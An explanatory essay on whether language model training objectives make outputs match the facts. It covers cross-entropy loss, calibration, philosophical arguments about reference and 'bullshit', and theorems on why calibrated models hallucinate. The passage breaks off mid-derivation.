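# Whether language model training objectives make outputs match the facts

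## What next-token prediction rewards

A language model is a computer program that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a passage is. It can write by picking one continuation after another. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers first train these models to predict enormous quantities of existing text, much of it from the web, and this training does not score whether the text is true. People nonetheless use the models to look things up. Whether the training makes a model's statements match the facts depends first on what it measures.

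### From text to probabilities

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common way to build them is byte-pair encoding, described in the slides for the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every pair of adjacent tokens in a body of text, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words usually end up as one token and rare words as several. This splitting can affect accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. They attribute this partly to the model receiving chunks like D/EEP/SEE/K instead of individual letters. A related model that spelled the word out first counted correctly.

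The model passes the tokens so far through a network with up to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. A setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before each draw.

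Training sets the model's weights by gradient descent. At each position in the training text, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is larger the less probable the model made the token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. At the next position, the model is given the actual text so far, regardless of what it predicted. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains each next token.

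A model might pick up facts by learning to predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include "The square root of 4 is 2" and a sentence naming Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*. A model that gives the last word of either sentence a high probability has learned something true. But another of their examples is "The professor said that he", and seeing many such sentences can teach a model to associate professors with men. Next-token prediction rewards learning both facts and prejudices, because both help the model predict text.

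This stage produces a base model, which continues text and may continue a question with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant by training it on demonstrations, human preferences or graded answers. The first step is usually training on example instructions and responses. This changes only the text and keeps the same next-token objective, as *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) notes. Later steps may use a different objective that rewards approved or correct answers.

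### The loss and its minimum

The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0 nats for a token with probability 1, 0.69 nats for probability 0.5 and 4.61 nats for probability 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The average penalty over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Many papers report perplexity, the exponential of this loss, which ranks models in the same order.

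*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains cross-entropy, a concept from information theory, as the average number of bits needed to store data from one source using a code designed for another. Here the source is the text and the model supplies the code, so a better predictor is also a better compressor.

Now fix one context. Write p(w) for the share of the time that the text continues with token w, and q(w) for the model's probability of w. The expected loss splits into two parts:

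L = −Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(w) log p(w), is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable the text itself is. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w)/q(w)], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from using probabilities that differ from those of the text. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Training can change only q, so the loss is lowest when the model exactly reproduces the distribution of the text.

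Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, state as a proposition that the text's own distribution uniquely minimises the loss in every context that the source of the text can produce. In contexts that cannot occur in the text, the loss does not constrain the model's output, which depends on how the network generalises. Neither H nor D contains a term for the world that the text is about.

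No real model reaches the minimum. Saunshi and colleagues attribute this to limited data, imperfect optimisation and the limits of what a given network can express. It is also hard to tell how far a model is from the minimum. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a word does not show how much is entropy and how much is excess, and that separating them would require asking humans. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) takes the lowest loss in its collection of models, about 0.71 bits per byte, as a rough estimate of the entropy. This is only an upper bound, since a better model could achieve a lower loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post about the company's own loss measurements, also treats the minimum as unknown.

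### Canberra and Sydney

Suppose "The capital of Australia is" appears many times in a corpus, followed 80% of the time by "Canberra", which is correct, and 20% of the time by "Sydney". Suppose also that each name is one token. We can then compare three models that differ only in the probability they give to "Canberra", with the rest going to "Sydney".

| Probability of Canberra | Loss on a Canberra sentence | Loss on a Sydney sentence | Average loss | Divergence from the text |
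|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

The model that matches the frequencies in the text has a loss of 0.50 nats, all of it entropy. The model that is nearly certain of the right answer has a loss of 0.93 nats, which is higher than if it gave the two cities equal probability. Compared with the model that matches the text, its loss is slightly lower on each Canberra sentence but much higher on each Sydney sentence.

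Gradient descent would undo the truthfulness advantage of the model at 0.99. If a model gives Canberra probability q, each Canberra sentence raises its score for Canberra by an amount proportional to 1 − q, and each Sydney sentence lowers it by an amount proportional to q. With 80% Canberra sentences and 20% Sydney sentences, the average change is proportional to 0.8(1 − q) − 0.2q = 0.8 − q. The score therefore rises on average for the coin-tossing model, falls for the model at 0.99, and stays the same when q is 0.80.

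In this example, a lower loss doesn't mean more truthful output because some of the text is false. The same can happen when every target answer is correct. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses a test with two options, on which a model always has the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time. Its loss is −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c), the same formula as before with accuracy replacing Canberra's share. A model that is right 85% of the time with confidence 0.99 has a loss of 0.70, while a model that is right 80% of the time with confidence 0.80 has a lower loss of 0.50. To match that loss, the more confident model would have to be right about 89% of the time.

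Because that model is stylised, they also trained a small network to report whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. They used strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy of the network every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, lower loss was strongly associated with higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, higher loss went with higher accuracy, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses.

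### What context changes

The 80% in the Canberra example is an average over every place where the sentence occurs, but a language model can also use the text before the sentence. Suppose that half of the occurrences are in encyclopedias, which always have Canberra, and half are in careless forum posts, which have Canberra 60% of the time. The overall share is still 80%. A model that doesn't use the preceding text can't get its average loss below 0.50. A model that uses it can give Canberra probability 1 after an encyclopedic opening, for a loss of zero, and 0.60 after a forum opening, for a loss of 0.67, which averages to 0.34.

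Lowering the loss therefore favours a model that adjusts its predictions to the kind of document it is continuing. This brings its predictions closer to the facts in an encyclopedia but moves them further away in the forum post, where the best prediction includes a 40% chance of Sydney. On a forum where most posters got the capital wrong, Sydney would be the most probable token, though the same model would still put Canberra first in an encyclopedia. At the minimum of the loss, the capital a model gives for Australia depends on the setting in which the sentence appears.

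### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

Jurafsky and Martin write that the training algorithms they describe have no way to ensure that the generated text is true. A plausible false statement from a model is called a hallucination, though Horokh and Rizzo's MIT lecture notes, *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (2026), use the word for any false information that a model outputs. Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training text, and others are invented. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates.

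The better response would have been an abstention, meaning "I don't know" or another way of not asserting anything. Next-token prediction treats "I don't know" like any other string of tokens, and at the minimum of the loss the model gives it exactly the probability it has in the text. In the Canberra corpus that probability is zero, because nobody there starts the sentence and then admits to not knowing. A model that always answered "I don't know" would have a very high loss. Kalai and colleagues observe that it would never state a falsehood but would fail at modelling the text.

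A model's probabilities could still be useful if they showed when to doubt it. A model has confidence calibration if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply, so that seven in ten of the answers to which it gives 70% are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give a reason to expect this from base models. If a model were 70% confident on some group of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its favourite answer whenever its confidence was 70%. If that correction is easy to learn, training should already have made it. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Nakkiran and colleagues present this step as a plausible assumption with partial theoretical support.

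Calibration is also a weaker property than it may sound. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 365 possible birthdays of a stranger would be calibrated and almost always wrong. Moreover, what the loss pulls the probabilities towards is the frequencies in the text. *Know When You're Wrong* accordingly expects good calibration when the training data represent the task well. If a model met many questions like the Canberra one, where the commoner answer in the text is always the true one, it would have 80% confidence in answers that were right every time. Where the commoner answer was a popular myth, the same 80% would attach to answers that were always wrong. (The theorems about hallucination rest on a different condition, distributional calibration, which compares the model's probabilities with those of the text's source and not with the facts.)

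### Three questions about truth

The question of whether this training makes outputs true runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The algebra above shows that the loss is lowest when the model copies the text's distribution in each context, so its outputs are then as true as the text is in that context. People disagree about how much follows from this, partly because text is a product of the world, and a perfect predictor of text would have to capture a great deal about how the world works.

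Real models have not reached the minimum loss, so lowering it further may well also make them more truthful. A model that raises its probability for Canberra from 0.50 to 0.80 becomes more truthful and lowers its loss. Above 0.80, becoming more truthful raises the loss. Researchers would have to measure which side of that point real models are on, and for which kinds of fact. OpenAI puts the loss on its own code at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Capabilities rose enormously over the same period, including the ability to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI adds that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task that people care about, and answering truthfully is one such task.

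To make a prediction, a model computes hidden states, which are long lists of numbers at each layer of the network. Two models could give identical probabilities for Canberra and Sydney in every kind of document but compute them differently. One might use separate statistics for encyclopedias and forums, while the other might hold a single internal record that Canberra is the capital, together with an estimate of how often each sort of writer gets it wrong. Both would have the same loss, because the loss depends only on the output probabilities, so finding out which of the two a real model resembles requires examining its hidden states.

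## Arguments from the nature of the objective

Several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to determine from the training objective whether language models represent facts, without examining any particular model's internals. Sceptics argue from what training lacks, such as contact with the world or a reward for truth, while their opponents argue from what good prediction would require.

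### The octopus

The best-known sceptical thought experiment comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English at first, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

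While they make small talk, A may not notice that the octopus has replaced B. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise that B gave to earlier inventions. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

Bender and Koller argue that a language model can't learn meaning from its training data alone, because those data contain only linguistic forms, such as marks or sounds. They take meaning to be a relation between these forms and something outside language, chiefly what speakers intend to communicate. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and notes that the claim has caused both debate and confusion.

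The argument's conclusion is about understanding, which is easily confused with accuracy. If B reliably told A which berries were poisonous, an octopus that imitated B well would do the same, whether or not it knew what a berry was. The bear example is more relevant to accuracy, because it suggests that a system trained only on text will fail in situations unlike those in the text. But the octopus not only lacks contact with the world, it has also read very little. Two islanders' messages might never mention bears, whereas a web corpus includes hunting manuals, physics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. If the octopus fails because it has read too little, its failure doesn't show that text can't contain the information.

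### How words come to refer

Another reply is that text was never pure form. Externalists about language hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he had learned it from a community where some people could tell the two apart.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a language model's words might refer to things through the history of its training text. People wrote that text while talking about things, so a model that takes the word "Canberra" from it might refer to Canberra, despite having no other contact with the city.

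The main question is whether a model takes part in the practice of using a word or only reproduces marks. Putnam imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, and argued that the trail doesn't depict Churchill. A language model differs from the ant because its output depends systematically on how people have used words. But someone who picks up a name normally intends to use it for the same thing others do, and it is unclear whether a model has any such intention.

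In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the vectors inside a language model can be about things in the world. They distinguish five senses of "grounding", including a connection to the senses and the body, and argue that this kind of aboutness is the one that matters here. On the theories they draw on, it requires that an internal state be causally connected to a thing and have a history that gave it the function of carrying information about that thing. They think that post-training on human preferences can supply such a history, and that a model needs neither a camera nor a body. Next-token training by itself is a harder case, because it directly selects for information about text.

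Fisher (2024) argues in *Large Language Models and Their Big Bullshit Potential* that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France and it outputs "The capital of France is Paris", the sentence serves as an answer and has its ordinary English meaning, because the model relies on human speech practices. Readers can therefore check whether the sentence is true without first deciding whether the model is a speaker.

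Reference makes a sentence capable of being true or false, but does not make it true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" successfully refers to both places and is false. If the externalists are right that the words in language model outputs refer, those outputs can be true, but this does not establish how often they are.

### Stochastic parrots

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued more broadly, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, that text from a language model is not grounded in any intention to communicate, any model of the world or any model of the reader's state of mind. They reasoned that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and that the machine has no ability to do so. In their view, readers supply the coherence, because people automatically form a picture of whoever wrote the text. In one of their examples, GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, continued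 a prompt about the Russian mercenary company Wagner with a fluent career history of its commander, including dates and postings. They call such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together linguistic forms it has seen, according to how likely they are to go together, without reference to their meaning.

Proponents of these arguments also cite evidence that some language models scored well on tests of understanding by exploiting superficial cues. Researchers showed this by altering the tests to remove the cues. The evidence comes from earlier models, such as Google's BERT. Superficial cues in a test are a poor explanation for how later models solved open problems in mathematics, although those models have also had extensive post-training.

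Murray Shanahan argued in a 2022 paper that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow which, so its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) accept the premise but reject the conclusion, because telling truth from falsehood might be a good way to predict words. Similarly, we can't infer that an investor who cares only about profit has no beliefs about companies, since accurate beliefs help to make a profit.

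Goldstein and Levinstein, in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, also deny that training a model to predict the next word implies that it has no representation of the world. They separately deny that memorisation and shallow shortcuts fully explain what models do.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare language models to animals under natural selection, which many philosophers think favours accurate beliefs. W. V. Quine remarked that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before reproducing. But selection doesn't always favour accuracy. Rory Smead has described conditions in which misperceiving the payoffs of a strategic interaction has evolutionary advantages, and Peter Godfrey-Smith, Elliott Sober and others have modelled when it is better not to learn from the environment at all. Levinstein and Herrmann do not claim to have shown that language models have beliefs, and conclude that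 whether they do is largely an empirical question.

One weakness in the comparison with evolution is that language models are trained to predict what people write, including their mistakes. This training favours tracking the truth only as far as the truth affects what people write. An animal that is wrong about where the water is, by contrast, will go thirsty regardless of what other animals believe.

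### When knowing the truth lowers the loss

The truth affects what people write in ways that a model can use. In the earlier mix of documents, encyclopedias get every capital right and forum posts get each one right 60% of the time. Suppose now that the model's only clue to which kind of document it is reading is the capital the document has already given for another country.

A model that can't detect whether this earlier statement is true does best by giving Canberra a probability of 80%, its overall share, for an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that can detect this can adjust the probability and reduce the average loss to 0.47 nats. If the statement is true, the chance that the document is an encyclopedia rises from 50% to 62.5%, and the best probability for Canberra is 85%. If the statement is false, the document must be a forum post, and the best probability is 60%.

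The reduction in loss is small, but a model can achieve it wherever mistakes cluster by author. It also rewards a fairly general ability to judge a writer's accuracy, since a writer's mistake about Brazil is evidence of how accurate that writer will be about Australia.

However, a model that tracked what encyclopedias say would reduce its loss at least as much as one that tracked the truth. Levinstein and Herrmann raise this problem for researchers who try to find truth inside a model, since they might instead find a representation of what is commonly believed or asserted in textbooks. In a corpus like this one, the two differ only where the careful sources are wrong, and there tracking the sources gives a lower loss.

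Another reason to expect a model to learn something like a record of the facts is that it takes less space. A model that predicts statements about the capitals of 200 countries in ten kinds of document would need 2,000 entries if it kept separate statistics for each combination. A single list of capitals, plus an error rate for each kind of document, would take only 210. Much of this saving would disappear if each kind of document had its own common mistakes, because the model would have to store those as well.

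Levinstein and Herrmann make a more general version of this point using latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that help to predict observed ones. Someone predicting coin tosses, for example, might estimate the coin's bias. Latent variables can greatly reduce the computation needed for prediction, so Levinstein and Herrmann would be fairly surprised if we could not usefully describe language models as using them. They treat whether any of those variables amount to a model of the world as a further question.

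### Modelling what produced the text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a popular version of the case for world models in a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters, in which the detective gathers everyone on the last page and is about to name the culprit. He argued that predicting the next word requires having followed the plot.

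The general argument is that people, events and things produce text, and that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever produced it. Since training pushes language models to predict well, it pushes them to model the world.

The novel is an odd example because the culprit's identity isn't a fact about the world. The author chose it, and a reader who knew the genre's conventions might often guess correctly by naming the least suspicious character. A predictor has to model whatever determines the next word. That may be the plot or a convention in a novel, but it is a measurement in a table of melting points, so the argument works better for some kinds of text than for others.

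The argument also depends on what counts as predicting "well enough". Suppose the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has eight equally likely suspects. Working out the culprit reduces the loss on the name by about 2.08 nats, which is 0.00002 nats per token over the whole book. The real reduction would be larger, because understanding the plot also helps predict other words. But the loss counts every token equally, however much it matters to a reader, so a model could have a very low average loss and still fail at the few words that take the most working out.

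*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a more specific version of the argument. The immediate cause of a sentence is usually a writer with beliefs and goals. Andreas argues that when language models predict text, they sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of those beliefs and goals, and that these representations then shape what the models write.

If so, modelling the cause of a text can make the output less true, as it did with the careless forum posters. The same can happen with deliberate falsehoods. If a witness in the detective novel is covering for the culprit, the best prediction of the testimony is a lie, and an accurate account of what happened may help the model predict which lie.

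### Why a useful ability may be missing

Training might not produce a model that tracks the truth, even if doing so would lower the loss. If a simpler rule, such as giving the most common answer in similar documents, already provides most of the benefit, there may be little pressure to learn anything better. The investor example shows that someone who seeks only profit can have good reason to form accurate beliefs, but some investors do reasonably well by copying other people's trades. How closely a trained model tracks the truth depends on the data, and researchers have tested this by training models on corpora that contradict themselves.

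A model may also contain information about the truth without using it. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. A nephew who reverses every tip will make excellent forecasts, but these are not the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle invests according to the original tips. Likewise, a researcher could extract accurate verdicts from a model's hidden states even if the model did not use that information.

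Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Levinstein and Herrmann set three conditions for an internal pattern to represent a property such as truth. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern in performing its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The last condition matters because a state that could never be wrong about a statement couldn't amount to a mistaken belief. Reasoning about the objective can't show whether a particular model meets these conditions. Researchers have looked for such patterns by using probes and by studying models trained on moves from the board game Othello. Levinstein and Herrmann's own tests of probes gave discouraging results.

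### The bullshit thesis

Even if a model uses information about what is true, one might object that it has no regard for the truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) defend a view of this kind in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar pays attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care about it. Fisher's example of a bullshitter is a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do.

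Hicks and colleagues define bullshit as any utterance produced by a speaker who is indifferent to whether it is true. They argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is meant to produce convincing text rather than accurate text. On their account, its correct answers are therefore bullshit as well as its false ones. They call this "soft" bullshit, and reserve "hard" bullshit for cases in which the speaker also means to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT may also produce hard bullshit, but this depends on more controversial assumptions about minds.

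Fisher objects to the first case because it is unclear that a model without mental states can be indifferent to anything. Hicks and colleagues could reply that indifference is just the absence of concern, but even then, something without intentions may not count as a speaker. For example, the wind isn't asking anyone to be quiet when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees.

Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, under which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Some models bullshit under this definition, but a model doesn't have to. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed account of the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In November it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its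 possible outputs. But a model could also learn to decline questions about unfamiliar events without assessing whether they happened, so the changed answer is weak evidence of checking.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, raises two objections to the claim that ChatGPT bullshits. First, Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, such as winning votes. An actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true, but isn't bullshitting because he has no such motive, and Routledge argues that chatbots have none either. Second, a model can track truth indirectly. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it still helps people find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the one that makes the sentence true. In a longer article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that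 earlier replies, including Fisher's, did not fully answer Hicks and colleagues on their own terms, and draws on philosophical accounts of what gives an artefact its function.

A model trained to match text is an unreliable guide to the facts wherever most of the relevant writers are mistaken. This failure is predictable, like that of a compass, which is no use for finding geographic north close to the magnetic pole.

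Hicks and colleagues could accept all this. They already allow that convincing text will often be true, since people are right more often than chance, and they point out that human bullshitters are often right too. The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "indifferent". If Australia had chosen Sydney as its capital, encyclopedias would list it, and models trained on them would answer "Sydney", so the output is sensitive to the fact. But if Australia moved its capital tomorrow and nobody wrote about it, next-token training would go on rewarding "Canberra", so the objective is indifferent to the fact in another sense. Both claims can be true, and how far a user can rely on the answers depends on the output's sensitivity.

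Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) make a similar objection, which Wyatt summarises and develops in *Output first*. They argue that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call those models wholly indifferent to it. They also object that Hicks and colleagues' account condemns every output equally. Wyatt compares two cases. In one, ChatGPT is asked for five recent articles on a philosophical topic and lists five that don't exist. In the other, Claude is asked to review a draft and finds real flaws that its author had missed. Both responses are bullshit on Hicks and colleagues' account.

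Wyatt proposes to judge the output instead. On this definition, an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims, so the invented articles count as bullshit and the useful review doesn't. This is a more practical way to use the word, but it requires looking at the outputs, whereas Hicks and colleagues wanted to learn something about every output from the way the system was built.

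### False outputs as guesses

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares language models' false statements to a student's guesses on a test. Alexander recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school. Students could also answer "John Smith" to every question about who did something, since they would have a tiny chance of being right and nothing to lose, but embarrassment stops most of them. Alexander argues that language models have no shame, and that their training consists of guessing, with rewards for right guesses and no punishment for wrong ones. On this view, the thing to explain is why models ever stop making things up. Alexander's answer is that companies train them out of it, to some extent, after the base model is finished.

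Next-token loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so the claim about punishment is wrong for this kind of training. When predicting a stranger's birthday, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates has an expected loss of 5.90 nats, compared with 10.47 nats for a model that puts 99% on one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The training therefore rewards probabilities that reflect the model's ignorance.

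The problem arises when the program has to write an answer. It draws one date, so a probability of 1 in 365 becomes a plain statement that the birthday is, say, 4 March, with no sign of how uncertain the prediction was. Next-token training never required the model to choose a single date. Alexander's exam better describes tests that give no marks for either a wrong answer or "I don't know" than it describes this training. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scoring rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

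Alexander also writes that researchers see activity in features related to deception when a model hallucinates, and infers that the model knows it is probably wrong. The essay's original title called the outputs lies, but friends talked Alexander out of this because the model isn't hiding a better answer. The evidence is hard to interpret because a feature that is active when a model writes about deception might also respond to fiction, role-play or low confidence. An active feature doesn't by itself establish that the model has judged its own statement false.

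Alexander's argument is stronger against people who take hallucinations as proof that models are blind pattern-matchers. A system that had to name a birthday for every stranger would produce false ones whether it had an excellent internal picture of the world or only word statistics. Such invented facts are therefore poor evidence for either view. A more informative test would be whether a model's answers become less certain, or change to "I don't know", on questions where it lacks the facts.

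## Theorems on why models that fit their training text state falsehoods

A model with the lowest possible loss on error-free training text would state no falsehoods, because it would match the distribution of that text exactly. Real models learn from a limited sample and must assign probabilities to sentences outside it. Several theorems show that a model that does this well will still produce falsehoods, even when its training text has none, and some of the theorems estimate how often.

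### Facts that the text leaves out

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider statements such as a post's claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Nobody could infer this without seeing a report of it, and countless similar sentences about other people, foods and days are just as plausible but false. They call all such statements factoids, whether true or false. They set aside systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule behind them and so has no statistical reason to get them wrong.

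In their model of the world, a random process first determines which factoids are true and how often people write about each one. This gives a distribution p over the true factoids. The training text is a sample of n independent documents from p, each containing at most one factoid. A learning algorithm turns the sample into a language model with its own distribution, g. The hallucination rate is the total probability that g gives to false factoids. In this version, the language model writes documents without prompts.

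The missing mass is the chance that the next document from p will state a fact that appears nowhere in the training text. Nobody can observe it directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents. Suppose that ten posts report lunches. One lunch appears in four posts, another in three, and three more lunches appear in one post each. The estimate is then 3/10. This works because a post removed at random can stand in for the next document. Its lunch is missing from the other nine posts only if that lunch appeared once, which is true of three posts out of ten. With n documents, the estimate is usually within roughly 1/√n of the true missing mass.

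This fraction is the singleton rate, which Kalai and Vempala call the monofact rate. It may not be tiny, even for a corpus the size of the web. They point out that developers try to remove duplicates from training text, and that in many kinds of data the share of items appearing only once stays about the same as the dataset grows. The notes of public meetings, for example, may contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere.

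### Distributional calibration and the first bound

The theorem also uses distributional calibration to express how well the model fits the text. A model has this property if, when factoids are grouped by the probability the model gives them, each group has the same total probability under the model as under p. Each factoid in a group B of |B| factoids then has probability p(B)/|B| under the model, which is the average probability of the group's factoids under p.

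A perfect copy of p meets this condition, but so does a useless model that gives every factoid the same probability. Kalai and Vempala measure miscalibration as the distance between g and this group-averaged version of p. This distance is zero for a calibrated model and can't exceed 1.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration over pieces of information because calibration over tokens can be almost meaningless. Trigram models, an old type that predicts each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated token by token, but they mostly produce gibberish and so state few plausible falsehoods. On this account, modern models hallucinate more because they are better at producing statements that could be true.

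With a probability of at least 99% over the facts and the training text, Kalai and Vempala's bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300·(true factoids)/(false factoids) − 7/√n

Suppose half of all lunch posts report a lunch that appears only once, there are a million false factoids for each true one, and n is a million. The last two terms come to 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would make up at least 49% of the lunches it wrote about.

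The argument for the bound has two steps. First, the source puts a share of its probability, the missing mass, on facts that are not in the training text, and a calibrated model has to put about the same share on unseen factoids. Averaging within groups could shift some of this probability to factoids from the training text, but the shift is small because unseen factoids are far more numerous. Second, nothing in the training text shows which unseen factoids are true. Since nearly all of them are false, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

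Kalai and Vempala also show that one can't improve the bound much, by describing an algorithm that memorises every fact in the training text. If the singleton rate is 0.3, the algorithm repeats a memorised fact 70% of the time and writes a random unseen factoid the other 30%. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is at most 0.3. They acknowledge that it is neither efficient nor a good language model.

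### Generating and judging

Facts about lunches and birthdays are an extreme case, since no rule connects one to another. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove a more general theorem that covers any kind of error, by comparing writing valid text with recognising it.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. The source p of the training text produces only valid texts, and the model has a distribution p̂ over both sets. The paper then defines a classification task called "Is-It-Valid", which is to label each text as valid or as an error. Half of the test items are drawn from p, and the other half are chosen uniformly at random from E.

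Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. It labels a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. This threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error, p̂(E).
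- err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid items that the model mislabels when used as a classifier.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts above the threshold. It measures the difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often the source does.

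The proof treats the two kinds of mislabelling separately. The first is labelling an error as valid. Each such error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test items, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

The second case covers valid texts that the classifier labels as errors. Let B be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. The source produces texts in B with probability p(B), all of them valid, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to err_iiv. The model produces texts in B with probability at least p(B) − δ. At most |V|/|E| of this probability goes to valid texts, since there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

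For example, suppose a model must complete a statement of a person's birthday that never appeared in its training text, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. One of the possible texts is valid and 364 are errors. Since 1/365 is below the threshold of 1/364, the classifier labels every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half of the test items, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 0 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

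The theorem doesn't depend on how the network works or, Kalai and colleagues add, on whether it predicts one word at a time. Any distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, so the errors come from fitting the distribution of the text, although a particular network may add others.

### Why lowering the loss makes δ small

The bound has force only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument that cross-entropy training makes it so. Multiply the model's probability for every text in T by some number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This changes the loss by

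log(1 − p̂(T) + s·p̂(T)) − p(T)·log s

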